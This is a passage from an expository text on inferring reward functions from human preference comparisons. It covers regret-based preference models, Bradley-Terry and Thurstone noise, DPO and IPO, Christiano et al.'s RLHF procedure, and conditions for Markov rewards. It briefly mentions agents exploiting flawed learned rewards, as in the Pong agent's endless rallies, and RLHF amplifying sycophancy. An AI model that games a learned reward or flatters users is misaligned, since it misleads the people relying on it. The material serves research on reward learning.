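People would also struggle to answer such questions about realistic tasks. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that infinite trajectories contain too much for anyone to take in, and that probability distributions over them contain even more. But a person who watches an agent take a risk may judge whether the risk was worth taking, which means evaluating a lottery without seeing it written out.

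### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues build a preference model on this idea. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably still prefer the second clip.

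The usual model, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return model, compares only the rewards within each segment and so favours the first car. Their alternative uses regret, the expected return that the agent gave up by not taking the best action. For a segment $\sigma$ it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big( V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t) \big),$$

where $V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ are the value and action-value functions of the best policy, so each term is the action's advantage with its sign reversed. The probability that a person prefers one segment to another is then

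$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}.$$

If chance plays no part, the intermediate values cancel and the regret reduces to

$$V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}}) \Big).$$

Regret is the best return available at the start, minus the reward the agent collected and the most it can still collect. The speeding car has high regret because its final state is so bad. In a deterministic environment, the two models make the same predictions for full trajectories that begin in the same state and run to the end.

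When outcomes are uncertain, regret depends on the decision, not on how it turned out. Suppose a person who judges by regret compares the slow supplier with the risky one, which has an even chance of A or C. On the (3, 2, 0) scale, the slow supplier is the better choice, so she prefers it even if the risky supplier's parcel happened to arrive the same day. On the (5, 2, 0) scale, she prefers the risky supplier even if its parcel got lost. One noiseless answer therefore shows whether $p$ is above or below one half.

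Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the optimal policies. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. If the person compares all segments of a given length, the optimal ones rank highest, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces her answers ranks the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal actions. The proof assumes only that she chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal, so it holds with or without noise in her choices. It also holds when the discount factor is unknown or a constant is added to every reward, because any such change that alters the optimal actions also alters the regrets.

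The result is limited because it assumes that the person already knows which actions are best, and because it holds only for the environment in which she judged them. Suppose she has judged only the slow supplier and the risky one. The rewards (0, 2, 5) for A, B and C give the same regrets as (5, 2, 0), because an even chance of 0 or 5 has the same average in either order. If a third supplier then becomes available that delivers 90% of orders the same day and loses the rest, it is worth 4.5 on the correct scale but 0.5 on the reversed one, so an agent with the reversed scale would avoid it.

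Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the state that follows an action, then any data computed from $Q$-values, including regrets, leaves the action's expected reward undetermined wherever its transition probabilities change. In the parcel example, also asking for a ranking of the states would exclude (0, 2, 5).

### The delivery experiment

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues asked subjects recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either ended the episode. Each move had a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, with 1 added for a coin and 1 subtracted for a roadblock.

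The researchers taught the subjects these rewards as dollar amounts and let them drive the van on practice maps. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed subjects who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, and discarded answers of "can't tell", which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They measured each model's fit by its cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the subjects' answers. Lower is better. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability:

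| Model | Loss on held-out answers | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | about 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | about 57% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment was clearer. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, subjects tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of about 0.3 or higher.

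The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. With roughly 18 to 90 answers per training set, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The choice of pairs doesn't seem to have favoured the regret model, because the researchers had collected a second batch purely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model performed worse than random driving.

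The regret model is slower to train because every candidate reward function has its own optimal values. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance. That was manageable with six reward features on a small grid, but they expect it to be harder in complex tasks.

The experiment can't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes, because the van's moves involved no chance. Without chance, the regret model makes the same predictions as a model based on how much a segment changed the expected return. Their predictions can differ when a bad decision has a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and the interface.

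### Can people recognise the best behaviour?

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by using a map on which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route from most cells was hard to find. The regret model still fitted better than the partial return model, so it can be useful even if people recognise optimal behaviour imperfectly. However, the subjects had just learned the exact rewards and could see the whole map, which is more than people usually know about a task.

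In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing people each segment's regret would bring their answers closer to the regret model. They showed these numbers to 43 subjects but not to a control group of 42. The regret model fitted the first group's answers significantly better. This suggests that people without the numbers either couldn't work out regret accurately or weren't using it.

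The researchers also taught subjects to calculate regret, with ten people in each group. This again improved how well their answers fitted the regret model, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often. But when subjects applied the method in a new game with different rewards, the training had no detectable effect on the fit. Training people to add up rewards still had an effect in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since the people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others.

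Fatigue adds noise to a person's answers, but false beliefs can push them consistently in the wrong direction. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure. A person prefers a path to the left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. A learning algorithm that uses the regret model with the true layout treats her answer as if she also knew that layout. It can fit her answer only by placing a large reward on the left, even though she chose that path to get the robot to the treasure.

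Their alternative is to score a segment by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

which adds to the rewards collected the person's own estimate $V$ of what will follow. The learner infers both $r$ and $V$. Her mistake about the grid then ends up in $V$, and $r$ still describes what she wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a version with optimal values for $V$ and logistic noise, so that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two bootstrapped returns.

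Marklund and Van Roy prove that this can recover the reward even from noiseless comparisons, under two assumptions. The first is that a reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories. The second is that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the lottery of futures she imagines following it. These imagined futures may be wrong, but they must come from one consistent picture of how the agent and the environment behave, in which the starting state has no lasting effect. The theorem also requires comparisons between segments of every finite length, which is far more data than anyone would collect. But the person doesn't have to know the best policy or how the environment works.

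*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It assumes that people understand how events will unfold under the policy they are evaluating, which they may be able to learn from watching the segments, but it doesn't assume that they know the optimal policy.

### What each comparison can recover

The table assumes unlimited data and people who answer as the model says. It leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur.

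| What the person compares | What the learner can recover | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Single states, without noise | Their order | The relative sizes of the gaps |
| Segments of any length, without noise | The order and sign of the rewards, and limits on their ratios where the environment allows suitable sequences | Often the exact ratios, and sometimes the optimal policy |
| Full trajectories, without noise | The order of their returns | How returns divide among steps, and in some tasks the optimal policy |
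| Segments of any length, with Boltzmann noise of known $\beta$ | Every reward | Nothing |
| Segments of equal length, with the same noise | Differences between their summed rewards | A constant added to every reward, which matters if episodes can end early |
| Full trajectories, with the same noise | Differences between their returns | A constant, and how returns divide among steps |
| Lotteries over full trajectories | Returns up to a positive affine transformation | The zero and unit of the scale, and how returns divide among steps |
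| Decisions, judged by regret | The optimal policies in that environment | The rewards of individual outcomes, and the best behaviour if the environment changes |
| Segments of any length, judged by bootstrapped return | Preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories | The unit of the scale, and a constant added to every reward |

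## Inferring numbers from how often one option is preferred

Most systems that learn from comparisons infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people express it. This works in theory if people make Boltzmann errors of a known size. Language model training most often uses the simplest case, where people compare single items, such as two replies to the same prompt.

### The Bradley-Terry model

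We have already met the Bradley-Terry model with the returns of segments as scores. Here each item has a score $r$ of its own, and the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of preferring one item to the other. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

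Suppose a person compares the three parcel states many times. She prefers A to B 95% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the gaps in score are $\ln 19 = 2.94$ and $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If C has a score of 0, B has 1.10 and A has 4.04.

With thousands of replies and few answers about each, an engineer can't read the scores off in this way. Instead she looks for scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

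$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ is the reply that the labeller preferred and $y^-$ is the one she rejected. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the scores usually come from a language model with an extra output that produces one number at the end of the reply. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Compute a score for each of the two replies.
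2. Apply $\sigma$ to the difference, which gives the model's probability for the labeller's actual choice.
3. Push the preferred reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down, each in proportion to one minus that probability.
4. Move on to the next pair.

If all scores in the parcel example start at 0, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, so an answer for A pushes the scores of A and B apart with a strength of 0.5. When the gap between them reaches 2.94, an answer for A pushes them apart with a strength of only 0.05, while an answer for B pushes them together with a strength of 0.95. Answers for A are 19 times as common, so the pushes cancel and the gap stays the same.

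### What the scores leave open

The loss contains only differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to one prompt therefore doesn't change the loss, and the constant can be different for each prompt. Statisticians usually fix the constant by setting one item's score to 0 or making the scores add up to 0, as Cattelan notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). The constant doesn't matter when an agent chooses among replies to one prompt, but it means that scores can't be compared across prompts. For example, a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a medical answer doesn't show that the poem is the better reply.

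The unit of the scores depends on how noisy the answers are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one by assuming, among other things, that the noise has a scale of exactly 1. If the true scale is the same for every pair, this assumption only multiplies all the gaps between scores by a positive constant, which is harmless.

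If the noise varies between prompts, the fitted gaps can't be compared across prompts. Suppose labellers take more care over one prompt and halve their noise. A difference in quality that would have produced a 75% majority now produces a 90% majority, and the fitted gap doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. A system that has to trade quality on this prompt against quality on others will give this prompt twice the weight, although the difference in quality between the replies hasn't changed.

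### Another model of the noise

Louis Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927. In his account, a person perceives each item's value with some random error and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an item's average perceived value, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the errors, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same account if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided.

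Setting the denominator to 1 gives gaps of 1.645 and 0.674 for the parcels. These are in different units from the Bradley-Terry gaps, so what we should compare is $p$, B's position between C and A:

| | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 2.94 | 1.645 |
| Gap between B and C | 1.10 | 0.674 |
| B's position, $p$ | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| Predicted rate of A over C | 98.3% | 99.0% |

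Suppose one supplier delivers the same day with probability 0.28 and otherwise loses the parcel, while another always delivers a day late. An agent with the Bradley-Terry scores chooses the first supplier because 0.28 is above 0.272, while an agent with the Thurstone scores chooses the second because 0.28 is below 0.291. Both models fit the same answers perfectly, so the decision depends on which curve the engineer chose.

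Engineers often choose the logistic curve for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) prefers Bradley-Terry to Thurstone partly because its formula is easier to compute, and notes that the two give nearly identical estimates. This is roughly true for moderate majorities, where switching models is almost the same as changing the unit. The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.60 times the Thurstone gap at a rate of 60% and 1.63 times at 75%, but 1.79 times at 95% and 1.98 times at 99%. The models disagree about the parcels because one majority is moderate and the other is large.

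The two models can give very similar numbers, as Cattelan's main example shows. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to compare six universities as places for a semester abroad. If we count each "no preference" answer as half a vote for each side, 66% preferred London to Paris and 72% preferred Paris to Stockholm. On a scale where Stockholm is 0 and London is 1, those two rates give Paris a value of 0.59 under either model.

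### Telling the models apart

Comparing A directly with C could distinguish the models, but the rates they predict differ only slightly. C should win about 17 of 1,000 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about 10 under Thurstone. To keep the risk of picking the wrong model at 5%, whichever model is correct, an engineer would need about 2,900 comparisons of A with C, even if the rates of 95% and 75% were known exactly. If she has to estimate those rates too, she needs roughly 4,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs.

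Errors in the rates can matter as much as the choice of curve. If the person prefers A to B 94% of the time rather than 95%, the Bradley-Terry model puts B at 0.285, and the agent should refuse the gamble. An estimate of 95% from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points. The engineer would rarely have enough data for a decision this close. If the supplier delivered the same day with probability 0.4, the agent should take the gamble under both models, and she wouldn't have to choose between them.

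Suppose the engineer assumes neither of these curves, only that a larger gap produces a larger majority, in the same way for every pair. The rates of 95% and 75% then show that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, so $p$ is below one half. The rate for A over C doesn't narrow this further, because for any value of $p$ below one half, some curve fits all three rates. The figures of 0.272 and 0.291 come from the assumed shape of the noise.

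### Unanimous answers

If the person prefers A to B every time, widening the gap between their scores always makes these answers more probable, so the loss keeps falling and no finite gap is best. Statisticians call such data separable. Cattelan describes the same problem in sports, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite score under either model.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for extreme values or otherwise limiting how far training can go. One simple version minimises $-\log \sigma(d) + \tfrac{k}{2} d^2$, where $d$ is the gap and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result if every answer favours A over B and the gap between B and C stays at 1.10:

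| Penalty $k$ | Fitted gap between A and B | B's position, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.17 |

An agent would refuse the gamble with probability 0.28 in the first row and accept it in the other two. The person's answers are the same in all three rows, so the difference in the agent's choice comes from the setting of $k$.

Most preference datasets have this problem for almost every pair of replies. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that these datasets typically compare any two replies only once. The preferred reply has therefore won 100% of the recorded comparisons, but one comparison doesn't show whether it would win 55 or 99 times out of 100.

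A reward model still produces finite gaps because it scores every reply with the same network, which pools answers about replies it treats as similar. If labellers prefer the concise reply to the wordy one in 75% of such pairs, the model may learn a gap of about 1.10 for concision. But this figure could come from labellers who each choose the concise reply 75% of the time, or from a population in which three quarters always choose it and the rest never do. In the second case, the rate measures how many people hold each view, not how strongly they hold it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such a mixture of labellers, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary.

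The choice of pairs also affects what the model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, the model may learn about format or when to refuse a request, but not about subtle differences in truthfulness.

### Obvious differences and important ones

More answers about each pair would solve the problem of single labels, but the size of the majority still would not measure how important the difference is. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one improvement corrects an obvious spelling error and another replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the improved reply nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the improvements as equally large.

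Suppose each improved reply wins 99% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 4.60. An engineer has to choose between a version of a chatbot that corrects the medical error on one prompt and a version that corrects spelling errors on two others. Under the fitted rewards, the spelling corrections total 9.19 and the medical correction 4.60, so the engineer would choose the second version. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical correction is worth 100 and the spelling corrections are worth 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total, so the engineer should choose the first.

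But people make few mistakes when a difference is easy to see, whether or not it matters much. Conversely, most labellers may miss a serious error in a long technical answer, so only a small majority prefers the correct answer and its fitted advantage is small. The correct answer may even lose, because labellers sometimes reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

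### Preferences that don't add up

The Bradley-Terry model also requires log-odds to add across comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 19 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 57 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four replies where they don't. Reply *b* beats *d* 98% of the time, *d* beats *c* 94% of the time, and *c* beats *b* 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends partly on how often each pair appears in the data.

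The compromise can reverse which of two groups of replies is preferred on average. The paper divides the four replies into two groups and averages the true log-odds over all pairs with one reply from each group. This average favours the group with *a* and *b*, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give that group the lower average reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

After fitting a reward model, engineers usually train a policy $\pi$ to earn high reward without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. The objective is

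$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from the reference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), removes the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy for this objective has a known form,

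$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}.$$

The policy takes each reply's probability under the reference, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But we can rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

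$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies, so the term cancels, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

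An engineer can now train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. If the reference policy gives two replies the same probability, $\lambda$ is 1, and people prefer one of the replies 95% of the time, the trained policy should produce that reply 19 times as often as the other. In the original paper, DPO performed as well as existing methods or better, with almost no tuning.

DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry function $\sigma$, so it still assumes that the size of the reward gap between two options can be inferred from how often one is chosen over the other. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\Phi$ would generally produce a different policy from the same answers.

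DPO also leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which someone decides whether to keep or replace an engine. Keeping it has a reward of 1.0 if the mileage is low and 0.2 if the mileage is high, and replacing it always has a reward of −0.5. Inferring the rewards from the optimal policy gives 0.24 for keeping the engine at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. The difference between keeping and replacing is still correct in each state (1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage). But the two rewards for keeping the engine are in the wrong order, because the inferred rewards are shifted by a different constant in each state.

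Unanimous answers cause the same trouble as before. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, the loss then pushes the rejected reply's probability towards zero relative to the preferred one, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalty for leaving the reference policy was supposed to prevent this. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error,

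$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2,$$

so that a unanimous pair has a finite target of $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is 5. The engineer still chooses the number, but does so openly. IPO has its own limitation, which *Preference as Reward* (2023) points out: it controls the ratio between two replies' probabilities, but this doesn't stop both of them from drifting far from the reference.

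### When the method works

The case for Bradley-Terry is strong when people's mistakes depend on how much the options differ in reward. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if the model is correct and the network can represent the true reward, the best possible scoring function is the true reward, apart from the constant for each prompt, even though people never have to state a number.

The assumption that majorities grow with differences in value is most plausible when the options differ in one respect. Suppose several summaries of the same article differ only in how many important facts they leave out. The more facts a summary omits, the worse it is and the easier it is to recognise as worse, so larger differences in value should produce larger majorities. This is much less likely in a dataset that mixes spelling, medicine and poetry. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the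 model as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values follow a logistic curve.

An engineer can also rely less on the choice of curve by adding intermediate items. Suppose two new delivery times split the gap between A and B into three steps. If the person prefers the faster delivery 75% of the time at each step, and also prefers B to C 75% of the time, then all four gaps are equal whichever curve is used, and B's value is a quarter of the way from C's to A's. This method still assumes that the noise is the same for every pair, but it doesn't assume that the noise is logistic or normal.

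A system that only has to pick the best option, with no chance involved, doesn't need accurate gaps. But when it has to accept a worse result on some prompts for a better one on others, training can fall well short of the best achievable result even under one version of Bradley-Terry noise, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) report in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*.

### Recent tests and current practice

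In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) developed a test of whether a set of comparisons fits a given curve. The test estimates the scores from half of the data and measures how far the choice rates in the other half are from the predictions. To set the difference above which the test rejects the curve, they simulated data for which the model was true and took the value that only 5% of the simulations exceeded.

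They applied the test to the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare replies from two chatbots and vote for one. They started with the five chatbots that appeared most often, then added more, and split the data at random many times for each group. With the smaller groups, the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both fitted well, and about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 chatbots, about 60% of the splits exceeded it. The researchers suggest that groups of around nine are small enough for accurate ratings.

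The test compared whole chatbots, so it doesn't show whether scores for individual replies fit. The researchers also recorded which chatbot's reply appeared first. Both models assume that this order doesn't matter, so some of the misfit may come from users who favour one position. Even a good fit would not settle the question about the gamble over the parcels, because both models passed with small groups and they disagree about that gamble.

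The test needs repeated comparisons of the same pair, so it doesn't work on data with only one label per pair. When every item is compared with every other, reliably detecting a misfit half as large takes four times as many comparisons per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that testing the model takes about as much data as estimating its scores.

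Whitfill and Slocum also asked labellers how much they would pay for the better of two replies. The amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judgements of one pair, not for how the gap in value varies from pair to pair. Their argument about spelling and medicine therefore seems more damaging to the model than this finding.

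Despite these criticisms, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still describes Bradley-Terry as the basis of the most common objective for reward models. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says that almost everyone trains on pairs with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Labellers often give more detail. Anthropic's early interface for its Claude models, for example, had an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. Reducing these answers to chosen and rejected discards how strong the preference was. Cattelan describes extensions of both models that keep the grades by estimating how large a perceived difference has to be before a person moves from one grade to the next.

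## Dividing the value of a trajectory among its steps

Suppose an engineer knows a person's utility for every full trajectory, perhaps from questions about lotteries. A reinforcement learner still needs a reward at each step, and the rewards along each trajectory must add up to that trajectory's utility. Sometimes no set of rewards for the separate steps adds up correctly, and sometimes many different sets lead to the same behaviour.

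The lamp and its only bulb are an example of the first case. They come in two parcels, and either may get lost. Suppose the person's utility is 10 if both arrive, 2 for the lamp alone, 1 for the bulb alone and 0 for neither. If each parcel has its own reward, the lamp's must be 2 and the bulb's 1, which add up to 3 instead of 10.

### Fitting a sum to comparisons

Most systems that learn from comparisons of segments assume that a segment's value is the sum of the values of its steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known procedure. A neural network takes the observation and action at each step and produces a number. The sum of these numbers is the segment's score in the Bradley-Terry model.

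Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. She picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
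3. The system adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss on all the answers so far.

A small example shows how judgements of sums can yield numbers for single steps. A person compares pairs of deliveries, never single ones. She prefers A then C to B then B 73% of the time, and A then B to B then C 99.3% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 5, so

$$r(A) + r(C) - 2r(B) = 1, \qquad r(A) - r(C) = 5.$$

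The gap between A and B is therefore 3 and the gap between B and C is 2. Both the (5, 2, 0) scale and the (6, 3, 1) scale have these gaps.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because some mistakes happen however large the difference in reward is. They also trained several networks on different samples of the answers, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most.

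The human-labelled experiments were small by today's standards:

| Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, and as good as the true reward or better on some |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
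| A simulated robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the episode |

In the robotics and Atari experiments, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task judging less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Each of these results with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

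Christiano and colleagues tested two variations of their method that are relevant to how value divides among steps. On the robotics tasks, comparisons of single frames worked much worse than the same number of comparisons of clips. When they collected all the labels at the beginning, the network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not how to score, which led to endless rallies. New labels during training can correct this kind of error because people see what the agent does with the rewards it has inferred.

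### When a sum is legitimate

The network produces a number for each step whether or not a sum of such numbers describes what the person wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions her preferences must meet for the sum to be correct. It starts from preferences over lotteries of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

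If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a reward that adds up correctly always exists, because we can define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. The bulb then has a reward of 10 − 2 = 8 if the lamp has already arrived and 1 if it hasn't. But this reward may depend on everything that came before, and most reinforcement learning algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

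For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be a step $t$ followed by a history $A$. For each step there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$, the person is indifferent between two lotteries:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

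With $\gamma(t) = 1$, both lotteries are coin tosses. In the first, heads gives $t$ followed by $A$ and tails gives $B$. In the second, heads gives $t$ followed by $B$ and tails gives $A$. The chances of $t$, $A$ and $B$ are the same in both, so someone who only adds up values shouldn't mind which history comes after $t$.

To see why this produces a reward for each step, replace the lotteries with their expected utilities and rearrange:

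$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B).$$

The left side doesn't mention $B$ and the right side doesn't mention $A$, so both must equal some number that depends only on $t$. If we call that number $r(t)$, the utility of any history is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

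The lamp example fails the test. A coin toss between getting both the lamp and the bulb and getting nothing has an expected utility of 5, while a toss between the lamp alone and the bulb alone has an expected utility of 1.5. Someone who added up values would be indifferent between the two tosses. A smaller $\gamma$ doesn't help, because having the lamp makes the bulb worth 8 times as much, so $\gamma$ would have to be 8.

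Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, separate two requirements that are easy to confuse. Preferences are memoryless if the past never changes which of two futures the person prefers. The lamp's buyer meets this condition, because she prefers getting the bulb to losing it whether or not the lamp arrived. But memoryless preferences guarantee only a utility of the form

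$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h),$$

where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number. For the lamp's arrival $r$ is 2 and $m$ is 8. A plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger condition called additivity. One of its consequences is that the agent can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. This is a useful practical check. If the best way to do the second half of a task depends on how well the first half went, a sum of rewards may be wrong.

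### Tasks that need a memory

A standard counterexample comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A designer wants a robot on a grid to choose any one direction and keep going that way. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others. For all four to be optimal, moving left, right, up and down must each be an optimal action in every cell. A robot that zigzags then also takes an optimal action at every step, so its policy is just as good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must be optimal too.

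The usual solution is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If the robot's state includes the direction of its first move, the designer can give a reward of 0 for repeating that direction and −1 for any other move. If the state of the delivery task includes whether the lamp has arrived, the bulb can have a reward of 8 if it has and 1 if it hasn't. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of change for preferences that depend on the past. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, and the learner needs data about each state it distinguishes.

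In a small, fully known environment, a designer can check whether this is necessary. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or determines that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for a reward that gives the acceptable policies a higher value than the others. They ran it on random lists of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some lists had no suitable reward. Because the lists were random, these results don't show how often designers will meet the problem in real tasks.

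### Different rewards, same behaviour

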